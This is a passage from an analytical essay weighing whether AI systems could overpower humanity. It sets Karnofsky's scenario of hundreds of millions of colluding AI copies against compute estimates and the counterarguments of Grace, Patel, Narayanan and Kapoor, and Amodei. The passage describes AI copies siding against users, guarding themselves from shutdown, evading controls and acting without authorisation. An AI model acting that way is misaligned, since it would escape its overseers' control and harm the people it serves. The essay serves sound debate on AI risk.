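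Copies of one model share the same training, so they may easily understand and predict each other. This doesn't give them a common purpose. If a buyer and a seller both use the same model to negotiate, one copy tries to lower the price while the other tries to raise it. Copies might still side with each other against their users, but that depends on their goals and their chance of success. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic accounts of AI risk assume machines could take over very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, a machine has much more to consider before joining a revolt, such as what happens to it if the revolt fails.

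### Defeat without superintelligence

Holden Karnofsky, then an executive at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, that machines might be able to defeat humanity through numbers alone. He uses "defeat" to mean kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He imagines an AI system that arrives around 2036 and can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do, but no better. Training the system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so when training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run an enormous number of copies.

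Karnofsky measures computing power in FLOP, single steps of arithmetic such as one addition. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ of them and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ a second, so the training budget would pay for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years

That is 300 million copies working for a year, more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces and their reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip, until there were billions of them. Karnofsky compares them to a population as large as humanity, made up of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

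The starting number of copies would not be enough on its own. The United States has about 340 million people and could not defeat the rest of the world combined. Karnofsky's conclusion therefore depends on rapid growth afterwards. It also depends on the copies working together to overthrow humanity, which he assumes for the sake of argument.

### How many copies in 2026?

No publicly known model has been trained with anything close to Karnofsky's figure of 10³⁰ FLOP. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or one two-thousandth as much.

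Machines may be too expensive to run. In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion floating-point operations (FLOP) to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. They put human thought at 380 words a minute, or about eight tokens a second. At 300 billion FLOP a token, a copy of GPT-5 would need about 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP a second to match that pace.

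| Inputs | FLOP to train | FLOP per second to run one copy | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 300 million |
| Grok 4's training, Karnofsky's running cost | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 160,000 |
| Grok 4's training, GPT-5's estimated running cost | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10¹² | 6 million |

Even 6 million may be too many, because a machine can need more tokens than a person to do the same work. On a set of software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a programmer an hour. Denain and colleagues estimate that a person uses about 30,000 in that time.

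Developers also have many more chips than one training run uses. Denain and colleagues estimated that the chips OpenAI had for serving its users in 2025 were equivalent to 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. They estimated that these could run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the same computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's computing power would give only about 100,000.

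Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that roughly half of its computing that year went to serving users. Scaling up the estimate of 7 million workers gives about 13 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that OpenAI's computing power will roughly quadruple during 2026, which would be enough for about 50 million workers if newer models need no more computing power to run. They may need more, since developers often get better answers by letting a model think for longer.

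By the same arithmetic, all the AI chips in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, some 16 million H100-equivalents, could have run about 230 million workers. So the world may have enough chips for Karnofsky's 300 million long before 2036, but no single developer is close to having that many. These workers could also do only tasks that AI can already do, while Karnofsky's copies can do any job that a person can do remotely.

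*Counting AGIs* collects earlier guesses, including Tom Davidson's 30 million copies of a future GPT-6 and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 100 million human equivalents. The number depends heavily on when the AI arrives. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay by Amodei, argues that if such AI arrives soon, the hardware will support only millions of copies, or tens of millions at best.

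If 13 million workers quadrupled every year, they would equal the world's working-age population of about 5 billion in a little over four years. Epoch doubts that this pace can last. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and once little is left to take, they can grow only as fast as the supply. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and it would have to more than double every year to sustain the pace. Four doublings would bring it to $16 trillion, about half the size of the American economy. Better software could still increase the number of copies without new chips.

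Copying also answers part of Grace's point about the Manhattan Project. One clever machine could not match a hundred thousand people, but 13 million copies would outnumber them 130 to one, and Grace accepts that many AI systems together could make great progress. However, most people on the project built and ran factories, and a copy in a data centre can't do physical work without robots or human workers, which someone would have to let it use.

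### Hardware, property and trust

People control the hardware that the copies need. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of theirs and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A copy therefore depends on its developer, a cloud company and an electricity supplier, and any of them could cut it off. A huge population of copies would also be hard to hide because it would use so much electricity. The data centres OpenAI used had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes.

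Karnofsky agrees that the off switch would make things harder for the machines, but he takes little comfort from it. He expects people to put AI into every part of the economy because it is profitable, perhaps even into robots and weapons. He thinks a large population of AI copies would then probably find a way to protect itself from shutdown, with help from human allies. There might be warning signs, but in revolutions people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

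Rival companies and governments will have AI too, which might keep any one system in check. Karnofsky replies that this won't help if the machines all side with each other. That is a lot to assume, because no developer's machines were a majority at the end of 2025, so a revolt would need systems from different companies, with different training, to cooperate. The five leading developers each had the equivalent of 0.6 to 1.7 million H100s at the time, and together they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power.

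On several occasions in 2026, AI agents acted without authorisation in outside organisations' systems. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* mentions three such events in October. Developers halted part of their work after some of these incidents, but the agents did not gain lasting control over anyone.

Machines can't legally vote, and they generally can't own property or make contracts in their own name. A brilliant employee can save her salary, resign and start a rival firm, but an AI system's earnings go to its owner. Grace thinks that without these rights, machines may be at a severe disadvantage in trade and politics.

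She adds that AI systems make untrustworthy employees, because nobody understands them well enough to be sure what they value. Even a system with perfectly good values would have this handicap, since its employer couldn't check those values. Where trust matters, people may prefer a slightly less capable combination of humans and simpler tools.

People without legal rights have taken power before. The sultans of Egypt bought boys as slaves, trained them as soldiers called mamluks, and came to depend on them. In 1250 mamluks killed the sultan, and they ruled Egypt until 1517. Their legal status did not stop them, because the sultans had given them weapons and an organisation. Similarly, a company could hold property on behalf of an AI system that made all the company's decisions. People may also come to trust machines that behave well for years, whether or not the machines deserve it.

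### Authority and ordinary commerce

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), he gives the example of Donald Trump, who is powerful because he heads a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, and whose brain alone would not get him far. Patel suspects that games like Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this because they are designed to reward strategic reasoning by itself. He accepts that a machine could have a politician's drives and skills, but AI companies mostly train their systems for tasks such as programming, and he doubts that such skills bring much power.

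He even suggests that extreme power may correlate less with abstract intelligence than with height. In the Swedish records, however, cognitive ability contributed more than height to a man's chance of becoming a chief executive, although running a company is very different from running a country.

A president's power comes from his office, as Patel says, but a candidate has to win the office first, largely by persuading people, and AI has already out-persuaded experts in text conversations. A machine with a million copies also needs less cooperation than a person does. A human founder has to recruit thousands of employees and keep them loyal, while the machine can give the same work to its copies. This weakens Patel's argument as it applies to work that can be done at a computer, but much less as it applies to courts, police and armies, which take orders from people with recognised authority.

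Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink the world. Automated firms could have far lower costs. Denain and colleagues estimate that a debugging task that would earn a software engineer $50 to $100 costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5. If people own the automated firms and can still replace the machines that run them, the firms' success changes who is rich without letting machines dominate anyone. The danger would come later, if the owners left so many decisions to the machines that they could no longer follow what their companies were doing.

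### People with AI tools

Narayanan and Kapoor object to comparing AI with unaided people. Modern humans have nearly the same brains as their ancestors but can change the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as one more tool. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. They accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and think people should concentrate on stopping those capabilities from turning into power.

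Grace argues that an AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 who had an image generator. She thinks agents would still have some advantages over people with tools. An agent can keep the final goal in mind at every step, whereas a tool does only its own part of the job. An agent can also use its abilities without stopping to pick up a tool. People who are quick at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but they probably don't choose better mortgages, because anyone choosing a mortgage will use a calculator. So she guesses that the gap between agents and people with tools may be small for large, important tasks.

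Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in chess a human partner adds almost nothing to the engine and does best by playing whatever it suggests. They attribute this to the engine's speed and think that speed is irrelevant in most other areas. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole. But the persuasion experiments suggest that speed matters more widely, since AI lost its lead over the best human persuaders when it had to write at their pace and length. Speed may also matter in war, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap for anyone applying it to the question of domination.

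Their comparison also assumes that the tools work for the people who hold them. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI systems that people turn to for help work against them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect audits, monitoring and strict limits on what each system can access to prevent this, and they think businesses will want such controls because unreliable AI loses money. They concede that having a person approve every decision usually fails, since the person either approves everything without checking or loses to a less careful competitor. They and Karnofsky differ mainly on whether lighter controls would hold against very capable systems, and neither has direct evidence about such systems.

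### What does extra intelligence buy?

Amodei imagines millions of copies, each cleverer than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks they would achieve a great deal but would not transform the world in days. An air force that is short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and in the same way a project may be short of something other than intelligence. He lists five things that could hold the geniuses back:

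- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and fears can slow down a technology that works, as happened with nuclear power.
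- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Amodei still expects intelligence to help a lot in some fields. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. Scientists had known about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to turn it into a method of editing genes. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

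A simple formula shows why the limits matter. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project's time and a machine thinks x times as fast as a person, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/x)

If thinking takes 80% of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the rest, a machine that thinks ten times as fast as a person finishes the project 3.6 times as fast. A machine that thinks a hundred times as fast finishes it 4.8 times as fast, and no machine can finish it more than 5 times as fast unless it also shortens the waiting.

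One critic, commenting on LessWrong's copy of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, argues that nobody can be confident these bottlenecks are unavoidable, because machines would put more thought into avoiding them than civilisation has ever put into any topic. Another suggests that human-like robots could carry out experiments at least ten times faster. If the waiting also took a tenth of the time, the machine that thinks a hundred times as fast would finish the project about 36 times as fast.

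Another commenter objects that Amodei's machines stay only a little cleverer than the best humans for years, and that Amodei gives no reason for progress to stop there. In a footnote, Amodei says AI will probably go on improving itself, but the other limits will make this matter less than people imagine. The commenter expects that if AI beats top experts in 2027, energy production could grow more than ten-billionfold by 2035, provided whoever is in charge goes as fast as possible. Energy production would have to double about every three months for eight years, whereas the latest doubling took roughly forty years. The world would then be using about a million times as much power as the Earth receives from the sun, so nearly all of it would have to come from space. The commenter gives no calculation showing that anyone could build so much so quickly.

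Amodei wrote his list with machines that want to help people in mind. He says a machine with good values would not want to break laws or harm anyone to get results faster. A machine trying to take control might skip clinical trials and ignore planning rules, so human constraints would slow it only where people could enforce them. It would still have to wait for cells to grow and factories to be built.
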